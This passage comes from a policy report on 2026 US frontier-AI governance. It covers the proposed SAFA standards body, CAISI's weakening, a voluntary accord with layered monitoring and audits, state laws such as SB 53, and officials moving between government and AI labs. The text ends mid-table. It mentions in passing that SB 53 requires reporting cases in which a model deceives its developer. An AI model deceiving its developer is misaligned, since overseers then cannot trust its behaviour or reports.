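Rival executives praised the idea, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that even Sacks thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped develop and which would put the new body under the SEC.

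Zuckerberg objected to the plan in an August essay, arguing that delaying a release by even a month would endanger America's lead over China (Drecksler, 2026, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg privately told Trump he opposes*). A 30-day review could take up that whole month, although a lab could prepare for the launch while it waited. Zuckerberg also discussed the plan with Trump by phone in the week of 17 August. Two unnamed people gave Politico different accounts of the call, and The Next Web reports both. One, a senior White House official, said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. The other said that Trump had called Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to change his position but wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. A company that influences who runs a regulator may have less need to block it.

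The White House drafted an executive order to create the body, but it stalled. Unnamed sources give two explanations, both of which may be true. 李 reports the first in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting: public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stopped the order. Stan relays the second, that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 also reports that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

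The plan's opponents therefore seem partly responsible for SAFA's lack of government oversight. Meta resisted the supervised version, so if SAFA turns into a club for three companies, Meta will have contributed to that outcome.

### What is known about SAFA

OpenAI confirmed the labs' cooperation on the record on 15 September. Two days earlier, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* had reported the talks, citing unnamed sources. CNN's sources gave a similar account in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). SAFA's name, functions, launch date and possible leaders all come from unnamed sources in a 24 September article in The Information.

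According to those people, SAFA would turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards, in addition to its planned work on testing, incident reports and auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough testing and wanted to supplement CAISI's work, but the division of labour was unsettled. The table compares this plan with the July proposal.

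| | Hassabis's proposal, July | SAFA as reported, September |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None at the start |
| Testing of models | A main task | Undecided |
| Outside auditors | Would help with assessments | SAFA would set their qualifications |
| Companies covered | Any developer of a frontier model | Meta and many open-source developers probably left out at first |
| Force | Voluntary, then compulsory | Powers unspecified |

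Leaving Meta out of the first round would spare it the cost of the tests, so the plan does not yet look like a way to burden competitors. But SAFA would also choose the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment, and it could later change the threshold. Some people in the industry worry that open-source developers would have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

The working group discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who heads the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The labs had not formally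 approached everyone on the list, but they had reportedly approached Krishnan about the top job, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

The labs hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December it was apparently still a plan, with no announced leader, members or rules, so nobody can yet compare its standards with what the labs wanted. SAFA may also have competition. OpenAI backs the Appia Foundation, which will write open specifications for checking whether AI systems meet international standards, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

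### The federal testers and the White House

CAISI was losing its independence while the labs were making these plans. Kahn reports that in April 2026 the administration hired Colin Burns as director and removed him within days because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Fall gave no public reason, and in November CAISI still had no permanent head.

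CAISI also lost influence to other agencies. The June order assigned the design of a classified testing process to the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the government's cybersecurity agency, NIST and White House officials, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). CAISI got no role of its own, and the Commerce Department would not tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Lawfare found the choice of the Treasury puzzling and suggested it might reflect Bessent's "outsized" part in AI policy.

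In August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies to go over its framework for evaluating AI models, but it had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this. The good reasons for keeping test questions secret hardly apply to a document that the largest developers have already seen. Of the events of 2026, this meeting comes closest to Cater's subgovernment, in which a few insiders settle a policy that outsiders cannot read.

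CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. Laffont and Tirole's model predicts missing findings when a firm has influence over its inspector. That explanation seems less likely here because OpenAI was asking for a stronger CAISI, the June order had classified part of the government's testing, and one of the unit's best-known public reports, from September 2025, had criticised the Chinese developer DeepSeek. American labs gain nothing when findings about Chinese models go unpublished. Still, outsiders can't tell whom the lack of publication protects without seeing the results.

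In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the unit, by then called CAISSI, report to two White House officials, science office director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Unnamed officials told The Information, according to Reuters, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the unit about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two unnamed former officials later told the Associated Press that the unit's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

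Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. Both are possible because the unit depends on the president. The railroad commission that Huntington studied courted the railroads because it needed political support to survive. CAISSI has less reason to court the labs, because they do not control its budget and could not protect its directors.

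### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House, and six companies signed a voluntary accord: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of protection:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
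2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other three layers.

The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. These commitments are better documented than anything about SAFA because the White House published them itself (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

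The companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but none for completing audits. SAFA was supposed to decide who is qualified to audit a lab, but the companies have to hire auditors before SAFA is likely to exist. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and pay it directly, much as borrowers do with credit rating agencies. If SAFA later certifies the auditors its founders already use, its standards may just describe what those auditors already do.

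Still, the accord specifies an action and a date, so outsiders will know in January whether each company has an auditor. It also covers Meta and Nvidia, which resisted the standards body. The administration was considering making the commitments law, but as of November it had not explained how it would check that companies were keeping them.

### Congress without a dominant committee

No committee dominates AI policy as the joint committee once dominated atomic energy. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee oversee NIST, the appropriations committees decide its budget, and the armed services committees handle the annual defence bill, to which legislators often attach unrelated measures. Members of Congress had to ask why CAISI's reports had stopped, whereas the joint committee would have known beforehand.

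Two bills proposed in September 2025 would give power over AI to different federal offices. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing of advanced models at the Energy Department. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules through the White House science office. A year later Congress had still not enacted a national framework, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

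The AI industry asked Congress for something valuable, an override of state AI laws, and failed twice to get it. This is the best test of the congressional corner of the iron triangle, and the railroads got much more from Congress in the 1930s and 1940s. Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all wanted the override, LexisNexis reports. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, after state officials from both parties had campaigned against the ban. Supporters then tried to add a similar measure to the defence bill, with Trump's backing, while the White House held back an executive order on the subject, according to Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025). Some Republicans in Congress opposed the measure, and Congress left it out of the bill.

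Campaign money could change this. In August 2025 the founders of Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules, announced more than $100 million in initial support. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Meta started its own political funds for state elections.

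AI political spending does not yet follow the pattern that Adams found in defence, because it has gone partly to opposing sides. A legislator who angers one company may gain support from another, which is closer to what Wilson called interest-group politics. But we can learn little from the totals about influence on committees. Testing for that would require comparing donations to members of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees with donations to similar members elsewhere, then checking whether the recipients' positions changed. A fund might also need to defeat only one or two candidates to frighten the rest, in which case most of its influence would never appear in the spending records.

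### State laws as rival venues

AI's critics can turn to state legislatures, much as opponents of nuclear power turned to courts and state governments. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have advanced laws on frontier safety. He calls this "reverse federalism", because the states are building a common approach for Washington to adopt.

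California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It is much milder than SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, by the hostile blogger itbb, lists what SB 53 dropped: the ability to shut a model down, safety requirements before training, and outside audits. The deadline for reporting an incident grew from 72 hours to 15 days, and penalties cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by Google, Amazon and Meta, said the law "does not impose any meaningful safety duty".

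The blog's claim that companies need not report anything until a disaster has happened is overstated. The law also requires them to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and to report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death. Still, the change from one bill to the next is the clearest documented movement toward industry's position in American AI law. It happened at the state level, without any federal agency or congressional committee. Industry lobbying may have caused much of it, but Newsom may also have thought the first bill was badly designed. The voluntary accord now calls for outside audits that California's binding law does not require.

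States can serve as a rival venue for AI rules only while they are free to make them. After Congress declined to override state laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and linked it to federal grants. The Justice Department created a task force in January 2026 to bring the challenges, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* described the planned order as a victory for AI industry leaders. A statute would have been a bigger victory, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The government still has to win in court or persuade states that need the grants.

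In 2025 OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws, but by September 2026 it was promising to support state legislation until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI may have changed its mind about the dangers, or it may have decided that mild state laws were the best template it could get for a federal law.

### An industry that wants different things

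An alliance needs an interest group with clear, shared aims, and the three SAFA labs only partly agree. They all want outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagree about who should have the final say. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block models from the outset, as the FAA can block an aircraft design. Altman has proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's plan for the United States, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), includes a federal evaluator that could not stop a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

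The companies outside SAFA have other reasons to resist. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Meta would face a review that its competitors designed. Huang also disputes the danger. He told a conference in September that predictions of human extinction are "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reports.

A divided industry can still produce a powerful faction. Three labs with the most capable models could write a standard without Meta's consent, and Meta would have to follow it if insurers, large customers or a future law relied on it. But Meta and its allies seem to have stopped a federal body without offering an alternative. Blocking a policy is easier than creating one, so the split favours companies that are content with no rules. Both camps signed the accord, which is voluntary.

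### Capture by firms or control by the president

Comparing what the labs sought with what they got makes them look less successful than the absence of binding federal rules alone would suggest.

| Subject | What a lab sought | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May executive order | OpenAI reportedly supported it | Trump signed a version with a shorter review |
| Anthropic's top models in June | Anthropic wanted to release them | The government froze them for weeks |
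| Standards body | The three labs wanted federal oversight | The draft order stalled |
| CAISI | OpenAI wanted more money and support for it | It stopped publishing, and its staff moved closer to the White House |
| National safety rules | OpenAI wanted mandatory ones | The companies signed a voluntary accord |
| State AI laws | Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to override them | Congress declined, and Trump ordered legal challenges |

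The labs did not get everything they asked for in any of these cases. An industry that had captured its overseers should have done better. But these are only the disputes that became public, and some of the requests may not have been sincere, since Wei and colleagues found a gap between companies' public and private support for regulation. A lab that calls for mandatory rules when it expects none to pass can improve its reputation without having to follow any. A lab accepting a binding rule that delayed one of its own products would be more convincing evidence.

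Meta has the best claim to have changed federal policy, along with SpaceX if the unnamed sources are right about Musk. They did it by talking to the president. That could meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture if the firms intentionally shifted policy and the shift harmed the public. It would not be an iron triangle, because no agency or committee had to cooperate. Trump may also have needed little persuading, since he had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". If he already agreed with the firms, they did not capture him.

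Presidential control has different dangers from control by firms. A captured agency would be expected to be lenient toward the whole industry or its most powerful members. Under presidential control, a lab's treatment can depend on its relations with the White House. The government froze Anthropic's models and removed a director who had worked at the company, which an agency under the labs' influence would be unlikely to do. The freeze may still have been justified, because officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the restriction.

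The next change of president will help distinguish the two explanations. CAISSI could start publishing again within months of a new administration if presidential control explains its silence, but a new president would make less difference if the labs or their technical dependence explain it.

### The labs' reasons, their critics and a proposal to divide the work

The labs have respectable reasons for wanting a standards body. A lab that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, and known rules would be easier to plan for than an overnight freeze. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and investors presumably dislike sudden bans. But a private body would struggle to deliver one of the main benefits Hassabis promised, because competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. After the Supreme Court's decisions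 on boiler and conduit standards, they could not count on a standards body's reputation to protect them.

Many critics think self-regulation will fail however the labs organise it. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI, Stan reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren has long accused FINRA, the model for the labs' standards body, of favouring the firms that fund it. Yoshua Bengio accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons, but told reporters the system needs a clear plan to become mandatory, with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Axios adds that the big labs already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups lack.

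Tabassi, Duffy and Nguyen, in their Council on Foreign Relations article, try to keep the industry's money and skills while limiting its control. They would divide the work into three parts and fund each separately:

- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies would pay for this work.
- **Infrastructure** is the shared equipment and software for running tests. The labs could pay for it through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.
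- **Evaluation** is the testing itself. Public-interest institutions would do it, for example by combining RAND's experience of classified research with the Center for Democracy and Technology's knowledge of civil rights.

The division in the Council proposal addresses a weakness in SAFA, which might write the standards, choose the auditors and run some of the tests with money from the same three companies. Under the proposal, a lab that disliked a standard could not cut off the salaries of the people who wrote it. The labs would also have to promise money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. Otherwise they could keep paying the testers while showing them less.

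Funding is the obvious difficulty. The article does not identify a donor for the specifications, and the federal testing unit's budget is small. Infrastructure can also influence what the specifications cover well. If the labs pay for software that measures hacking ability well and deception badly, the people who write specifications may set precise limits for hacking and vague ones for deception. An independent group would need the right to demand new measurement tools and someone to pay for them.

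The proposal also offers some protection against political pressure. A small group with security clearances would give the testers intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. The evaluators would publish unclassified ratings, give confidential findings to the lab concerned and keep dangerous details classified. Setting these categories in advance would make it harder for a White House to classify an embarrassing result after seeing it, though the president could still do so because he or she would retain authority over classified information.

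Tabassi, Duffy and Nguyen propose that evaluators certify a lab's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a model can change soon after it passes a test. They also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. The labs would lend technical staff to build the instruments, while scholarships and stable careers would produce evaluators who do not need a lab job. The proposed conflict-of-interest rules are meant to stop evaluation from becoming a "waystation to frontier company employment".

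## The careers of AI officials

A rule against using evaluation jobs as a route into the labs would matter most if testers often took jobs there. Two counts published in 2026 show where federal officials who worked on or near AI went next. Neither focuses on the people who test models or write standards, so most of what we know about those people comes from individual careers.

### Chief AI officers

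In 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Axios (2024) reported that 24 major agencies and dozens of smaller ones had named one by the end of May 2024. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, from October 2026, examined 27 former officers and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them.

Agencies could give the title of chief AI officer to an executive they already employed, such as a chief information officer. According to FedScoop, 89% of the publicly announced officers also held another post, and almost all were internal appointments. Someone who runs a department's data systems and holds a second title for a year or two will probably look for another job running data systems.

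Two former federal AI officials who have talked about their careers now work at companies that are not frontier labs. GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* profiles Travis Hoppe, who spent 15 years in federal service. He started with research on protein folding, moved into data analysis, became the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and now has the same title at GroundVue. GovCIO Media's *Taka Ariga's Take on Scaling AI After Public Service* reports that Ariga ran data and AI at the government's personnel agency and now heads Sol Imagination.

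The Brookings finding doesn't rule out moves into the AI industry, because a technology executive who leaves for a software company that sells AI is continuing an existing career. Since the study covers only former officers, it also can't show whether holding the title made anyone more likely to leave.

A chief AI officer's job was to coordinate their own agency's use of AI, promote innovation and manage the risks of that use, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. They did not regulate the labs. Desouza (2026) found that the Trump administration has focused on getting agencies to adopt AI faster. An officer who wanted a job at a lab might have favoured its products over a rival's, but had no safety test to weaken. Chief AI officers were more like the Pentagon officials who bought weapons and then joined contractors than like the railroad commissioners.

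### Former Biden officials at AI companies

The second count comes from the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on the executive branch. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 people when first published on 3 August. A later version by Beaty (2026) listed over 100, and the group was still updating the list in mid-September.

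The list is limited to people who held a senior post in the executive branch under Biden and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. The group ran targeted searches, judged people's seniority from their titles and the scope of their work, and checked their histories against professional biographies and government records. It defined "AI company" broadly to include chip makers, cloud companies, defence developers, start-ups, lobbying groups, venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI, and consultancies with AI clients.

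*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) reports that OpenAI had hired 22 of these people, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, 3. OpenAI and Anthropic together hired about a third of the total, and more than half worked outside these four companies.

Most of the officials Dardari describes had worked on national security, diplomacy or chips. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Defense Department official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, heads Anthropic's work with civilian agencies. Two of OpenAI's hires came from the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip factories. Mulligan and Meyer now deal with agencies as customers, so they could be very valuable to their employers without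 ever influencing an AI standard.

Dardari thinks the hires help the industry get both weak rules and lucrative contracts, and wants a future Democratic administration to keep "Silicon Valley Democrats" from setting AI policy. The Revolving Door Project also runs an "AI Villains" tracker of Trump officials, so it criticizes officials of both parties. Its campaigning is more reason to doubt its explanation of the moves than its count of them, because anyone can check the names and jobs it lists.

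Many of the moves have less sinister explanations. Biden's political appointees had to find new work in January 2025. The group concedes that the Trump administration's cuts may also have pushed out some career officials, but replies that the private sector has plenty of jobs outside AI. That is true, but AI companies were growing quickly, so we should expect some officials to have joined them even if the companies didn't want their contacts.

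The bigger problem is that the tracker includes only people who moved. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts. If all 100 people on the list had held one, about 2.5% of Biden's appointees would have gone to AI companies. But if, say, 300 of the 4,000 worked on technology and 60 of the 100 movers were among them, the rate among technology officials would be 20%. Nobody has counted the officials who worked on AI and went elsewhere or stayed, so we don't know which figure is closer.

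Hiring from one party can also annoy the other. Anthropic's Biden-era recruits aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. The company later came close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, after searching for months. It may have hired the Democrats for their expertise or to prepare for the next Democratic president, but presumably not for access to the Trump White House.

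### Testers and the people who lead them

Press accounts of the revolving door in AI often group together three kinds of people: technical testers, who run evaluations of models; policy staff, who write rules, negotiate with companies and advise elected leaders; and political figures, whom companies hire partly or mainly for access to governments. A tester who wanted to please a lab could test its model less rigorously, and a policy adviser could weaken a rule. A former minister who left office ten years ago no longer makes government decisions, but can still reach people in government.

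Paul Christiano, the best-known tester, led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that developed early tests for dangerous abilities. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*.

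At least two unnamed sources told VentureBeat that NIST staff had threatened to resign over his appointment. The staff reportedly objected to his links to effective altruism, rather than to the possibility that he would favor his old employer. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and often worry that AI could cause human extinction. People with these views tend to want stricter tests, although many of them work at the labs.

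Christiano, a possible scientific adviser to SAFA, now has roles at both the testing unit and the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody has shown that either role affected a test. But a cooling-off period would not address this overlap, just as one would not have stopped John James at ASME.

Christiano was one of five people named in the announcement of his appointment, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The others were Adam Russell, chief vision officer; Mara Campbell, acting chief operating officer; Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist named as senior adviser; and Mark Latonero. None of the four came to the institute from a frontier lab, but they get much less attention in discussions of the revolving door.

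The people who have headed the unit are a fairer sample than the tracker because nobody selected them for having changed employers, but the sample is tiny.

| Head of the testing unit | Earlier post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Economic adviser in the Biden White House | Left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at Anthropic | Removed after four days in April 2026 |
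| Chris Fall | Head of the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term | Resigned in July 2026 after about three months |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Director of NIST, a post he still holds | Took over from Fall |

One of the four officials joined an AI lab and another came from one. Kelly's move is the closest AI equivalent to patent examiners joining law firms. Fortune (2025) reported that she had left the institute, and The Daily Beast later reported that she was working at Anthropic. But she was a policy official who led testers and did not test models herself. In late 2024, under her leadership, the institute published test results for one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. A researcher would need hundreds of such decisions to tell whether the institute had favoured Anthropic.

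Stanciuc reports that the Trump administration treated Burns's past at Anthropic as disqualifying. His replacement, Fall, had spent part of his career running government science programmes (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). By choosing Fall, the administration avoided one conflict of interest but lost a director who had recently worked on frontier models.

The departure most relevant to standards was Laurie Locascio's. She was NIST's director until the start of 2025 and left to run the American National Standards Institute, a private organisation that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States and represents the country at ISO. A count of moves to AI companies would miss her, although she now leads a body through which American companies take part in international standard-setting.

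The British government has recruited some of its senior AI testers from the labs. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Such people may know where a lab's model is likely to fail, but they may also be inclined to test what the labs already test.

### Policy staff

Sriram Krishnan's career looks most like the old revolving-door pattern. He was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that wanted Congress to override state AI laws, before he became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reports that he played a central part in the administration's AI action plan. In May 2026 he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the government early access to their models. He left at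 the end of June and planned to start an outside institution to influence AI policy. The South China Morning Post reports that he gave no reason for leaving.

By September the labs had reportedly approached him about running SAFA. He had negotiated with Google as an official, and Google would help pay for the new job. Under the leniency hypothesis, he accepted weaker terms in May than another negotiator would have. But the government wanted early access, and someone who has arranged it once is an obvious choice to lead a body that may have to arrange it again. The skill hypothesis therefore explains the labs' interest in him at least as well. Testing these hypotheses further would require knowing the terms of the agreement, what each company first offered, and when anyone first mentioned a job.

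David Sacks was a special government employee until March 2026, so he did not have to leave industry to enter government. People with this status can serve for at most 130 days a year and keep their outside jobs. The Revolving Door Project points out that he stayed for well over 130 days after his appointment, but this does not prove that he broke the limit, which applies to days worked rather than calendar days. Most cooling-off rules begin when an official leaves, so they do little about someone who works on AI policy and invests in technology companies at the same time.

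Other people from Andreessen Horowitz have taken government posts. Common Dreams lists Scott Kupor, a former managing partner who runs the federal personnel agency, and a former engineering fellow who was acting chief AI officer at the health department. The firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, sits on the president's council of science advisers. In this administration, investors seem to have entered AI policy more easily than employees of frontier labs. Investors' goals may differ from the labs', especially if their money is in smaller companies.

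Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, reported in July that Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was returning to his former employer. He left after a turbulent period in which thousands of technologists quit the government, so working conditions there may explain his departure as much as Palantir's offer does.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI at the White House, with a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton has no background in an AI company. He is a lawyer who, in Trump's first term, chaired the SEC, the agency that supervises FINRA. He will probably understand the labs' preferred model of regulation better than their technology, which he will need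 other people to explain.

Some policy staff join the government from non-profits whose donors also fund an AI lab. Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. A major investor in Anthropic had funded the centre, which some people call a conflict of interest.

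The dates make a plan to help Anthropic unlikely. The centre opened in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, and the company was months old when Matheny started hiring. A simpler explanation is that the donor supported people who worried about advanced AI, and that some of them went into government while others founded a company. They could still have favoured the same rules because they trusted one another's judgment, which is roughly what Kwak means by cultural capture. Restrictions on later employment wouldn't affect this kind of influence.

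### Political figures

The British cases mostly involve politicians. George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer (finance minister), joined OpenAI to run its OpenAI for Countries programme. Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, joined Meta in 2018. The Information describes all three appointments and reports that Osborne's work covers computing capacity, worker training, the use of AI in public services, and safety and cybersecurity standards.

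Osborne left the government in 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old and sold nothing, so he is very unlikely to have favoured it in the hope of a job. British rules on jobs for former ministers apply for two years after they leave office, and had expired long before his appointment. If his appointment affects standards, it will do so through what he persuades other governments to accept.

Sunak did make decisions about frontier labs. As prime minister in 2023, he set up the institute that tests their models and hosted the first international summit on AI safety. He left testing voluntary, which could be seen as lenient, but most governments had no testing institute at the time, and he did not need to create one to please the labs.

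Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, later became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023. He publicly opposed strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, and the French government also pressed for lighter rules in the final negotiations. His contacts may have helped, but Mistral was France's most promising AI developer, so the government had an obvious economic reason to protect it even without his advice.

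OpenAI has also been hiring people with political experience in the United States, where many states are trying to regulate AI. Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* announces that O'Leary, a lawyer at the firm, is becoming OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, and mentions that it was already a client. She was once Gavin Newsom's chief of staff, but left years before he had to decide on California's AI safety bills.

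Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports three more hires for state policy, with ties to both parties. Jessica Schumer, who will cover the Northeast, is the daughter of the Democratic leader in the Senate. She was also chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and ran Amazon's public policy work in New York. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who managed public policy for Meta, will cover the Southeast. Both have done public policy work for other technology companies, so we cannot tell how much OpenAI is paying for their skill and how much for their contacts.

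### People who left the labs to criticise them

Former lab employees can also be a lab's most damaging critics. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned over concern that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risks surged over the next few days, partly because the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February.

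Others have left the labs to do the testing themselves. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Some of the nuclear industry's most effective critics also came from the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories. A rule barring everyone with a lab background from AI oversight would exclude people like Barnes as well as those who planned to favour the labs.

But public resignations are a poor guide to how a typical former employee would behave. People who leave in protest have usually given up hope of going back. A researcher who takes a two-year government post and stays on good terms with old colleagues has much more to lose from a harsh report, and a decision to soften it is unlikely to make the news.

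### Connecting a move to a decision

None of these records shows that an official changed a particular decision because of a past or future employer. Such influence would be easiest to look for in contracts. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) does this for Japanese firms, and a similar study could test whether Homeland Security bought more from Anthropic after Meyer joined the company, compared with departments that Anthropic had not hired from.

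The most useful record for studying model testing would be a list of everyone who has worked at the American and British institutes since 2023, including those who stayed, with the models they tested and any jobs they took next. A researcher could then take the testers who later joined labs and compare how many faults they found in their future employers' models with how many their colleagues found in the same models. The institutes are unlikely to publish this list because it would identify staff who work on classified tests, but an inspector general with access to personnel files could make the comparison and publish only the totals.

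## What changes when experts and employers are few

A patent examiner who hopes for a job at a law firm may treat that firm differently, but if she leaves, the US patent office can easily replace her because it employs thousands of others. Most theories of the revolving door assume that staff can be replaced this way. AI testing units are much smaller, and few people can do the work, so a departure can also reduce what the unit is able to find out. Scarcity affects the testers' incentives too, since someone every lab wants to hire has less need to please any one of them.

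### How many testers there are and what they earn

The UK AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, and it also has policy and operations teams.

We have to estimate the size of CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart. In July 2026 the British institute had more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That puts CAISI below about 33 people if the British total is 100, and below 50 if it is 150. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts for all of the agency's AI work, so CAISI should have fewer than that.

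| | American unit (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
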